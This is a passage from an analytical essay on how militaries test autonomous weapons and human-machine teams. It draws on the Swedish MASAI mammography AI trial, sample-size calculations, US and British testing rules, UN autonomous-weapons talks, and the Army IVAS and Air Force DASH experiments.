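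Testers cannot hide from a crew which weapon it is using, but they can hide other information. O'Hara and colleagues recommend that neither the crew nor the staff who deal with it during the test know what is about to happen, so that a controller's tone of voice does not give away the attacker. Assessors can score the crew's decisions from a written or edited record that does not reveal the weapon. Hiding the weapon matters most in doubtful cases, such as whether a driver was surrendering, because an assessor who believes in the new gun might score it more leniently.

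### How many trials

For a between-group trial, a standard formula gives the number of independent trials that each group needs to show a difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so if the two error rates are equal, the trial has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if the error rates are p₁ and p₂.

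Suppose crews err in 20% of decisions with the old weapon and 10% with the new one. The first factor is 2.8², or 7.84. The bracket is 0.16 + 0.09, or 0.25, and the squared difference is 0.01. So n is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 trials in each group. Smaller differences need far more:

| Error rate with the old weapon | Error rate with the new weapon | Independent trials per group |
|---|---|---|
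| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 20% | 15% | about 900 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 8% | 7.5% | about 45,000 |

The last row compares people using the old weapon with the team using machine A from the earlier calculation. That team was clearly better in the calculation, but confirming the difference would require staging 90,000 decisions, which no army is likely to do.

Showing that a weapon is no worse can also require many trials. Suppose crews err in 10% of decisions with either weapon, and the margin, the largest acceptable increase in the error rate, is 2 percentage points. The bracketed term in the sample-size formula becomes 2 × 0.10 × 0.90, the margin replaces the difference, and each group needs about 3,500 trials.

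All these figures are valid only if the trials are independent, and shots rarely are. A crew that mistakes a bus for a bomb and fires 20 rounds has made one mistake, so counting rounds would make the evidence look 20 times as strong as it is. Even separate missions may not be independent if the same crew carries them out. The officer who misunderstood Patriot's automatic mode could have made the same mistake on any day he had to give that order.

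A standard correction multiplies the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of missions per crew and r is the correlation between the results of two missions by the same crew. If each crew carries out 20 missions and r is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so the 196 independent trials become about 570 missions per group, or 29 crews with each weapon. Extra missions cannot make up for having too few crews, because when r is 0.1, ten crews never provide more information than 100 independent trials, however many missions they carry out. This problem is smaller in a crossover because testers compare each crew with itself.

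### Mammograms read with and without AI

A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) shows how these choices work in practice. It compared people using AI with people working without it. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's breast-cancer screening programme, and Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues wanted to know whether software could safely spare them much of that work.

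Earlier studies of stored images suggested that software was about as accurate as radiologists, or better, but those results don't show how accurate radiologists are when they use it. In a randomised trial that Sánchez cites, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In the trial reported by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a computer randomly assigned each woman to a group after her mammogram. Neither she nor the person who took the images knew which group she was in, but the radiologists did. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations scored 8 or higher, and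 radiologists were to look at these marks only after reading the images without them. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read. The trial compared separate groups of women, but its design was closer to a crossover for the radiologists, so a few exceptionally good readers could not skew the result much. One imbalance remained because only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, though just one of the 16 had less.

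In a trial of AI-assisted screening, the software failed to analyse 342 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists read these in the usual way, and the researchers still counted the results in the AI group. If they had excluded these examinations, they would have measured only how well screening works when the software works. A weapons trial should likewise count the times when the autonomous gun breaks down and its crew has to use something else.

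The researchers also planned a check after the first 80,000 women, when they could stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, against 5.1 in the other group. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported the cancers, false alarms and readings for all the women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round.

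| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Simply lowering their threshold for flagging a possible cancer would have produced more false alarms, so that does not explain the improvement.

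The main measure was the rate of interval cancers. Because using AI would save so much work, the researchers decided beforehand to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in the AI group, a ratio of 1.2 between the two rates. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published in January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.2, so screening with AI counted as no worse. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

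The AI group passed narrowly. On the usual approximation, 84 interval cancers in that group instead of 82 would have raised the upper end of the confidence interval to 1.21, and the group would have failed despite having nine fewer interval cancers than the other group. Only 175 interval cancers occurred among the more than 100,000 women in the trial. Any trial of weapons whose worst errors are rare will have the same shortage of events.

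The AI group's lead in cancers found grew from 20% at the interim check to 29% at the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the software and perhaps trusting it more. If we subtract the interim counts, radiologists found 94 cancers with AI and 59 without it among the last 26,000 or so women, a lead of nearly 60%. With so few cancers, the jump could be due to chance. But if learning caused it, a shorter trial would have underestimated what practised radiologists could do with AI, which would be a good reason to train them longer before testing.

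The trial tested a whole procedure, with risk scores, marks and less double reading, so it cannot show which part produced the benefit. Other researchers have put the same mammograms through both procedures, a paired design that removes any difference between the two groups of women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, did not see the software's results while reading. The software acted as a third reader and could send an image to a joint discussion. Radiologists cannot rely on or dispute an opinion they cannot see, so this part of such a study does not show how the software's opinion affects them. Two paired studies, in Sweden and Hungary, found only 4% to 5% more cancers with AI. Hernström and colleagues think that different software, and the radiologists' access to its results in MASAI, may explain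 why their increase was larger.

### From mammograms to weapons

Weapons testers could copy much of this. They could assign scenarios by computer, have the same soldiers work with both weapons, count breakdowns, and publish the margin before they start. But an enemy, unlike a tumour, will study the software and change to get past it. Suppose that the autonomous gun overlooks vehicles with a certain kind of roof rack, and that one vehicle in 1,000 has one. In a trial with ordinary traffic, the fault would hardly affect the results. Once bombers discover it, they will fit that roof rack to every car bomb. Testers therefore need an opposing team that is free to experiment and has time to learn the weaknesses of both weapons. The result will still depend on how clever that team is, and a real enemy may be cleverer.

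A fair comparison also requires finding out who was right. In MASAI, pathologists examined tissue to confirm the cancers, and the researchers followed the women for two years to find cancers that screening had missed. These checks still left some uncertainty. The AI group had 420 known cancers in all and the other group 355, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of real ones. Unless the difference was due to chance, either the second group still had cancers that nobody had found, or radiologists with AI had found some that would never have caused trouble. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

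Errors are easier to identify on a test range, because the testers decide who is in each vehicle. In war, it may be impossible to identify the people in a burnt-out car, and a crew may never learn that they let a bomber through. A force can therefore measure error rates well in a staged trial but has no dependable way to check that they still hold in war. MASAI, by contrast, took place within the screening programme itself.

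Staging also changes how people behave. Lång and colleagues let radiologists see the risk scores partly because they expected them to look harder when they knew cancer was likely and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was unlikely. Soldiers probably respond to expectations too. If half the vehicles in a trial carry bombs, crews may be far more ready to fire than on a road where one in 100 does. But a trial with realistic traffic would need a hundred vehicles to test the response to a single bomb.

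A false alarm in screening leads to another examination, while a false alarm at the checkpoint may kill a family. The women could also refuse to take part, as 172 of the 106,106 who came for screening did, but drivers on the road will have no such choice. This makes a 20% margin much harder to defend for wrongful engagements than for interval cancers.

### Tests against a fixed limit

Nuclear regulators usually ask whether a new control room performs acceptably, which is a different question from MASAI's. In integrated system validation, crews operate the control room through normal and emergency scenarios, typically in a simulator, and testers compare the results with performance criteria. O'Hara and colleagues explain that engineers used to treat a system as valid once they had shown that its components were reliable. O'Hara and colleagues reject this for complex systems because performance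 emerges from how hardware, software and people work together. Their reason for testing the whole system is much the same as Wood's, but they do not always compare the new system with an older one.

The criteria can come from four sources. A requirement, such as the time limit for operators to complete a critical action, comes from engineering analysis. A benchmark comes from measuring another, already accepted system under similar conditions. A norm comes from results with many earlier systems. The fourth source is expert judgement.

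With a requirement, testers need only one group of crews, and a weapon cannot pass merely because the old one was terrible. But the result depends directly on how hard the scenarios are. Suppose the limit is 5% errors. Crews with the autonomous gun err in 3% of easy scenarios and 9% of hard ones, while crews with the machine gun err in 2% and 6%. The autonomous gun passes an easy test and fails a hard one, so whoever writes the scenarios can decide the outcome. In a comparison, the machine gun does better on both tests. Comparisons can also depend on the scenarios, but at least both weapons are tested on the same ones.

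According to O'Hara and colleagues, testers have to cover so many conditions that they may collect too little data under any one of them for reliable estimates. Assigning scenarios to crews at random does not help much unless there are many crews. In an example from O'Hara and colleagues, a weak crew gets only easy scenarios and a strong crew gets only hard ones. Both succeed, and the testers approve a control room that the weak crew could not have operated in an emergency. The researchers recommend giving every crew a similar mixture of easy and hard scenarios.

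It is also difficult to ensure that the evaluators are independent. Joe and Hanes (2019) applied this kind of validation to control-room upgrades at four American nuclear units, and they list evaluator independence among the questions such projects have to settle, along with how realistic the scenarios must be. An army has the same problem when its own staff write the test for a gun whose purchase it has already announced.

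O'Hara and colleagues recommend a benchmark where no accepted requirement exists. None exists for wrongful engagements, since Additional Protocol I sets no limit on how many a crew may commit per 1,000 vehicles. A force can set its own limit, but to know whether that limit is demanding or lax, it needs to measure how often crews with the machine gun would exceed it.

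## What military rules tell testers to measure

Military rules require testers to examine the machine and often the people who use it. They generally do not require anyone to repeat the test with crews using the old weapon, so each force decides for itself whether to compare the autonomous gun's crew with the machine-gun crew.

### The American directive

The Pentagon last updated Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon until about September 3 to issue a new version and, as CSIS notes, ordered yearly reviews after that. No report of a new version had appeared by mid-November, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

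Most of its testing rules concern the machine. Developers must verify the hardware and software, and testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. For the gun at the checkpoint, testers would need an opposing team that looks for weaknesses like the roof rack. The weapon must also complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator.

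The directive also requires that operators have a display they can readily understand after training, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Testers can hardly check this without putting trained operators at the controls. If an officer did not realise that readying a launcher in automatic mode would fire it, as happened with Patriot in 2003, that would be evidence of a failure to meet these requirements. But a display can be clear enough to meet them without anyone counting how many of the gun's errors the operators catch.

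The U.S. Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. They must confirm that testers have assessed the weapon to a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or a loss of control. A gun that might kill civilians therefore needs stronger evidence than a device that might jam the wrong radio, and the officials decide how much stronger. They could ask for a comparison with a crew using a non-autonomous gun, but they could also approve the weapon without that comparison.

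Some weapons do not need this approval, including those that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision, if they target objects and not people. Patriot's automatic mode would ordinarily be exempt. These weapons must still be tested, but no senior panel has to judge whether the tests were good enough. Outsiders know little about how the panel judges other weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about which weapons it has reviewed.

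The lawmaker in that headline, Senator Ruben Gallego, fears the new version will weaken the tests. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits human judgment over the use of force. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies and ran the aircraft-identification experiments with Kahn, is less worried. He told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contains more continuity than change. Gallego was asking about a text that nobody outside the Pentagon had seen, so the two views don't really conflict.

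### Two guidebooks and a framework

The directive leaves the choice of test methods to others. In 2025 the Pentagon published two guidebooks on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers can still change the design. Operational testing comes later, when typical users carry out realistic missions.

The first guidebook, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), explains why testers can no longer try every important case. A small change in the input can alter a model's output, the output depends in complicated ways on the training data, and developers change the system quickly. Testers therefore have trouble generalising from particular tests, and the guidebook recommends involving them from the start of development.

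They also call it critical to test human-machine teaming and whether operators' trust is "calibrated", meaning that it matches how well the machine performs. They reason that if testers discover late that crews misunderstand the gun, the force may have to redesign the gun or its plans for using it, and both are expensive.

Here the guidebook draws on frameworks from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. One of them, from 2024, covers human-systems integration, the practice of fitting equipment to the people who will use it. The guidebook turns it into a list of actions for testers to include in their plans. These actions concern testing the team, and a project office can follow them without field-testing a crew with the old weapon.

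The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, covers machines that act physically in the world. It acknowledges that the Pentagon's models and measures of human-autonomy teams "are not yet comprehensive or mature". It also lists vague or untestable requirements as a problem. For instance, a requirement that a gun be "safe around civilians" does not specify anything a tester can measure.

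The guidebook also says that when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Wood places much more of that responsibility on the users, who choose where to send the weapon. The guidebook's view fits cases where no crew could correct a fault in time, while Wood's fits cases where a crew knowingly leaves the gun running in fog.

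The guidebook includes sections on measuring team performance, on human performance standards, and on certifying a system for particular tasks. A human performance standard is a kind of baseline, but which kind depends on whose performance it describes. Testers cannot use a standard for one person sorting footage in place of a crew with the old weapon. The guidebook does not cover automated tasks in human-operated systems or decision aids that do not act physically, so testers who want to build the strongest alternative by giving the machine-gun crew better software would have to look for advice elsewhere. The guidebook also states that it is not a directive.

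### Capabilities, interactions and outcomes

The Institute for Defense Analyses briefing that distinguishes teams from tools offers one way to organise the missing measures. In it, Wojton and colleagues divide the measures of a human-machine team into capabilities, interactions and outcomes.

Capabilities are what each team member can do. At the checkpoint, a tester might measure the share of harmless vehicles that the software marks as hostile in fog. Interactions are exchanges between members, and the tester might time how long the soldier takes to stop the gun after a false alarm appears on the screen. Outcomes are the results of the team's work, such as the number of wrongful engagements per 1,000 harmless vehicles.

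Testers can compare the two crews directly only on outcomes. The machine-gun crew has no software to mark vehicles and no autonomous gun to stop, so the first two measures have no equivalent for it. Those measures can still help explain why one crew did worse. If the autonomous gun's crew shoots too many harmless vehicles, slow reactions would point to the display or the training, while a high false-alarm rate would point to the software.

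A developmental tester who measured only capabilities and interactions could report good results for a gun that the force would be better off not buying. The framework makes it easy to see that such a test omits outcomes, but it does not specify how large a difference in outcomes should matter.

### Typical users, and a smaller test office

American law is stricter than the guidebooks about who takes part. It defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use "by typical military users". Major weapons must undergo this test before full-rate production. The manufacturer's engineers would not qualify as typical users, so the law requires testers to measure something close to the human-machine team, though it does not require a second group using the old weapon for comparison.

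The armed services mostly run these tests themselves. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The office approves the test plans for the weapons it oversees and gives the defense secretary and Congress its own assessment of the results. This gives the tests some independence from the service that wants to buy the weapon.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from about 94 staff to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said the office had been doing redundant work and work the law did not require. The law still requires an independent office and operational tests with typical users.

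Comparisons are more vulnerable to the staff cut because the law does not require them. A machine-gun group needs about as many trials as the autonomous-gun group, so a service that wants to save money or time will be tempted to drop it. Someone in the test office would then have to notice, argue for keeping the group and hold up the plan if necessary. With half the staff, the office has fewer people to do that for each weapon. This is a prediction from the numbers, and nobody has yet shown that the services have run fewer comparisons since the cut. A small office could still protect comparisons by concentrating on the few weapons whose errors would be worst.

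### The safety standard

Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 standard practice for system safety, analysts start by identifying hazards, the conditions that could lead to an accident. They rate how severe the accident would be, from negligible to catastrophic, and how probable it is, from improbable to frequent. The two ratings together give a risk level, which determines how senior an official has to accept the risk.

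These bands are too coarse for comparing crews. In the standard's example figures, a "remote" accident has a probability between one in a million and one in 1,000 over the life of an item. If the probability of such an accident were one in 2,000 for crews with the old weapon and one in 200,000 for crews with the new one, analysts would put both in the same band, although the first figure is 100 times the second.

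Analysts assess software differently because the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate. They classify software by how much control it has over dangerous equipment. It is autonomous if nobody could intervene in time to prevent an accident, and may be semi-autonomous if there is time for an independent safeguard to work. They combine this class with the severity of the possible accident to decide how thoroughly engineers must examine and test the software.

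Where the accident could kill someone, software in either class gets the most thorough examination, so a stop button would not exempt the autonomous gun. But the classification depends on whether the soldier has time to press the button, not on how often soldiers press it when they should. The software would be in the same class whether the crew catches 70% of the gun's errors or 20%.

This is the main criticism of the standard as a tool for judging teams. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues more broadly that accidents often happen without any component failing, because people and machines can each do what their designers expected and still interact badly. One of her examples is the shooting down of the two Black Hawks over Iraq, where one controller did not pass on what another needed to know, and no faulty part was the cause.

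The standard does consider people, so the criticism is too strong if it means otherwise. Its definition of a system includes personnel, and one of its optional tasks is to analyze the hazards of operating and maintaining the equipment. An analyst could therefore list "operator approves a false alarm" as a hazard. But the standard has no method for measuring how often that happens, or how the rate changes after a long quiet period.

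The September guidebook recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that grew out of Leveson's work. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who controls what. They then look for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances and ask why someone might give them. Analysts applying the method to Patriot might have picked out the order to ready the launchers, which was harmless in one mode and deadly in the other. In that case, they would have recommended that the Army change the procedure or the training. The method doesn't produce an error rate, so testers can't use it to show which of two crews does better.

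The standard also defines an accident as an unintentional event, so safety analysts might not count a mistake like the sergeant's attack on the wedding party, in which the crew hits its intended target.

### Legal reviews and the British rules

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

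The article does not mention users. Under the usual interpretation, lawyers assess the weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost anything. Assessing expected use involves some assumption about who will use the weapon. If the gun's instructions require six weeks of crew training, a lawyer can take that training into account and make it a condition of approval. If the lawyer sees only the software's test results, the review will cover little more than the machine.

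A review also differs from a comparison because the lawyer must decide whether the law permits this use of the gun, and the machine-gun crew's record does not settle that. That record may become relevant later, when a commander has to choose between the two weapons under Article 57. States need not publish their reviews, so outsiders can rarely tell which crews the lawyers had in mind.

The United Kingdom has ratified the protocol and added its own rules. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), applies to AI throughout British defence, including office software and weapons. It puts into practice five principles the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

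The reliability principle requires a system to meet its design criteria and perform as expected within acceptable limits, which means comparing the machine with its specification. The understanding principle requires the people who work with a system to have an appropriate grasp of it and its outputs. None of the five principles calls for a comparison with crews who lack the system.

The British rules require the ministry to keep checking a system's reliability, including when it sends the system into a new context. The American retesting rule, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, covers changes in the system's operating state, such as those that machine learning may cause. Moving an unchanged gun from a country road to a market street would clearly call for a check under the British rules.

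### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

The *Rolling text* (2025), the GGE on LAWS's draft of December 2025, says that states should make sure commanders and operators understand what a weapon can and can't do and what effects to expect in different circumstances. States should do this through training and through tests that include "realistic simulations" of operational use. They should also provide understandable displays and do what they can to prevent automation bias. These measures cover the whole team, although the word "should" leaves states free not to take them.

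The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Operators should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should deactivate itself. None of this requires comparing the weapon with a baseline, so a state could satisfy the draft with a gun that its crews know makes more errors than the machine gun.

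Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a binding treaty, supported the paragraph on understanding a weapon's effects but urged caution about tests based on realistic simulations. Caution is justified when the simulations include people, because a government could write its own rules for how simulated operators behave, as the minefield researchers did, and then report that its operators catch most errors.

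The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records their chair listing what they agreed, including a requirement for human control and judgement and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Those measures are based on the requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

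The agreement contained less than some had hoped. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The December draft is therefore only a rough guide to the final wording. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own forms of control. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations.

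Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the review conference, which ended in Geneva on November 21, gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty immediately, as 163 states had urged in a resolution the month before. Until there is such a treaty, these talks do not oblige any state to test autonomous weapons in a particular way.

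### What testers still decide

Even if an army followed all of these rules with the autonomous gun, its testers would still choose how experienced the crews are, how many vehicles carry bombs, how to weigh a missed attacker against a dead family, and how many errors are too many. They would also choose whether to bring in a machine-gun crew and how well to equip it. The earlier examples show that each of these choices can reverse the result.

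Written guidance leaves much to the people in charge of a project. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a 2021 memo that encourages verification and monitoring. Four said their project's requirements did not match the memo's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole Pentagon, and some were at an early stage. The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

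Pressure to field weapons quickly also affects these choices. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises an order of September 28, 2026 on counter-drone weapons, not all of which are autonomous. Under the order, legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. When one service has cleared a system, others facing the same threat must use that service's test results to speed up their own approvals. They may not repeat a safety review for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version followed in November.

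Sharing test results between services saves time, and for purely mechanical faults it loses little. But if one service tested a weapon with experts and another plans to give it to recruits, the results may not apply. Someone has to decide whether a less experienced crew is a material change. If they decide it isn't, the second service may field the weapon based on an error rate that its own crews could not match.

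The same order requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the new weapon. The risk of delay depends on how well crews can defend themselves with the equipment they already have, so commanders need an estimate of that ability from a trial or good records.

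## Trials of troops with and without the new system

The U.S. Army has published the results of a trial comparing soldiers with new and old equipment, although the new equipment was a headset and not a weapon. In 2022 an infantry company carried out missions with the headset and with its existing equipment, and it did better with its existing equipment.

Microsoft developed the headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), for the US Army, which wanted to equip more than 100,000 soldiers with it. Thermal and low-light cameras help the wearer see at night, a transparent display adds a compass and information about the rest of the unit, and a wireless link shows the view from the rifle's sight in the goggles. The soldier still chooses every target, so IVAS is not autonomous. But the trial compared people using a new system with people using the old one on the same kind of task,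 which is the comparison Wood wants for autonomous weapons.

### Soldiers with the IVAS headset

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) followed the headset through several years of tests. *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, its public report covering 2022, describes the decisive test.

The Army had already compared soldiers with and without the headset in April 2021, at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. That test included a 48-hour mission for a whole company and several events in which some soldiers wore IVAS and others used their current equipment. The public never learned which group did better, because DOT&E put the details of effectiveness in a restricted edition of an earlier report with the same title. In the public edition, it wrote only that "a few challenges remain". The Army then postponed its main demonstration from September 2021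 to May and June 2022 so that Microsoft could correct the faults.

In March 2022 soldiers tried a version with a better display. The display's improvement varied from one headset to the next, and soldiers were no happier with the sensors or with how well they could detect and recognise the enemy. Yet this version met its requirement for the average time between serious breakdowns, which would have encouraged a buyer who looked only at that requirement.

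The demonstration, again at Fort Bragg, included two 72-hour company missions with IVAS and one with the current equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges, by day and by night, with both sets of equipment. On one range they shot individually from fixed positions, on another they advanced in pairs, and on the third they manoeuvred as a squad.

DOT&E reports that the company was more successful in its missions with the equipment it already had. By itself this is weak evidence. If the equipment made no difference and the three missions were equally hard, the mission with the current equipment would still be the most successful one time in three. The public report also does not give the order of the missions, and if the company used its old goggles last, it would have had two missions' practice by then.

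On the firing range for pairs, soldiers hit fewer targets and engaged them more slowly with IVAS than without it. DOT&E gives no hit counts or times, so the size of the difference is unknown, and it has not published results from the other two ranges. But the soldiers' complaints make chance a less likely explanation for the difference. Most reported at least one physical symptom, such as dizziness, headaches, nausea or neck strain. They also complained of poor vision in low light, little peripheral vision and difficulty shooting, any of which could make a soldier slower to hit a target.

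A longer trial might have narrowed the gap by giving the troops more practice with the headset. They presumably knew their old night-vision goggles much better, and some people get used to a display that makes them queasy. But practice would not have widened the field of view or made the headset less cumbersome.

Soldiers complained that they could not tell friend from foe through the IVAS headset, but the published results cover only mission success, hits and speed. We therefore don't know whether soldiers wearing it shot at more people they should have spared. They might have shot at fewer, if they were so unsure of what they saw that they held their fire. In that case, IVAS would have been safer for bystanders despite doing worse on every published measure.

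Despite these gaps, the trial showed that the company was better off without IVAS, which the testers could not have learned without the mission in the old equipment. A test of the headset alone would still have shown that soldiers disliked it and that it often broke down.

The Army continued the headset program. It planned to issue 5,000 headsets of the version used in the trial, with improved reliability, and 5,000 of a second version, IVAS 1.1, with a better low-light sensor. Meanwhile, Microsoft would redesign the shape for a third version, IVAS 1.2, which would go into full production. By 2024 the Army planned no further operational tests of the first two versions, according to a later DOT&E report with the same title. Selected units would get IVAS 1.1 under a limited safety release so that the Army could learn from their experience.

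In August 2024 two infantry squads tried IVAS 1.2 at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state. The Army wanted to know whether the new shape worked better with soldiers' weapons, whether the sensors met their requirements, and whether the network could support some robotic systems. Testers can answer all three questions without a comparison group using the old goggles. The Army also planned a larger operational assessment for the spring of 2025 and intended to begin fielding at the end of that year. DOT&E urged it to make that assessment realistic and stressful. The assessment could show whether the redesign had closed the gap found in the 2022 trial only if it also included soldiers using their existing equipment.

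### Battle managers with and without software

Since 2025 the U.S. Air Force has run a series of two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants are mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control room or a radar aircraft. The controllers who failed to warn the F-15 pilots about the Black Hawks did similar work. During each experiment, software companies build tools for the participants at an unclassified office in Las Vegas. The tools recommend actions but do not fire weapons.

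In the first experiment, in April 2025, battle managers had to decide whether they could and should attack, rescue or resupply something that had appeared on the map, or take some other permissible action. Four companies and a team of military programmers wrote software for this task. To measure its effect, the organisers had American and Canadian battle managers first work through a combat scenario with only their existing tools and training, then face "similar but not identical" scenarios with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*).

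Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the experiment, said the software cut the average time to reach a decision to a seventh. He said it also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Cannon called this an initial analysis. Henley works in Air Force public affairs, so the published account comes from the service that ran the test and hopes to use the tools.

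Everyone worked without the software first, so practice could have improved the second set of results. But practice is unlikely to explain most of a sevenfold difference in speed. If people took seven minutes per decision in the first scenario, and practice alone would have cut that to five, a one-minute decision with the software would still be five times as fast.

The claim about errors is more fragile. Suppose that the battle managers made errors in 20% of their first answers, that practice would have lowered this to 15%, and that the software also erred in 20%. The software's errors would then be on a par with those of people facing the problem for the first time, but a third more frequent than those of practised people. (These figures are invented, since the Air Force published no error rates.)

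The scenarios had to differ so that the battle managers couldn't reuse answers they remembered. But if the first scenario was harder, that would also have made the software look better. A crossover trial that balanced the order of tools and scenarios would have avoided both problems.

Henley does not report how many battle managers took part, how many problems they faced or how many solutions the assessors checked. "Three times as many valid solutions" could mean 9 against 3 or 900 against 300, and 9 against 3 could easily be due to chance. The battle managers had also helped the developers improve the tools during the fortnight, so crews who had never met the developers might get less out of the tools.

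### Six thousand solutions to twenty problems

The second experiment, in July 2025, tested software for choosing weapons. When ordered to destroy a target, the software ranked the aircraft, ships, missile batteries and other systems that could do it. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the final demonstrations compared the speed, quantity and quality of work by people alone and by people using the software. This is the right comparison for a force deciding whether to adopt the tools, but the published results mostly describe what the software did.

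Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme by then, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster than people and produced thirty times as many. The machines' error rates were again comparable to people's. Ohlund added that about 70% of one company's recommendations were sound, and that correcting one algorithm would have raised this to over 90%. The second figure is a forecast because the company had not made that correction.

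At the same error rate, a machine that produces thirty times as many answers makes thirty times as many errors. If 70% of 6,000 solutions are valid, 1,800 are not, or about 90 for each of the 20 problems. At 90%, there would still be 30 invalid solutions per problem. Nobody will read 300 options in the few minutes available, so the important figures are how often the top few options are sound and how often the battle manager notices when they aren't, neither of which the Air Force published.

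The reported times cover different parts of the task. Henley writes that the machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds, whereas an airman told DefenseScoop that the whole process took about ten minutes in the run without software. After the machine's list appears, the battle manager must still read it, decide whether to believe it and choose an option. Someone who accepts the top option without reading the list will be very fast, so a time saving can result from automation bias as well as from a useful tool.

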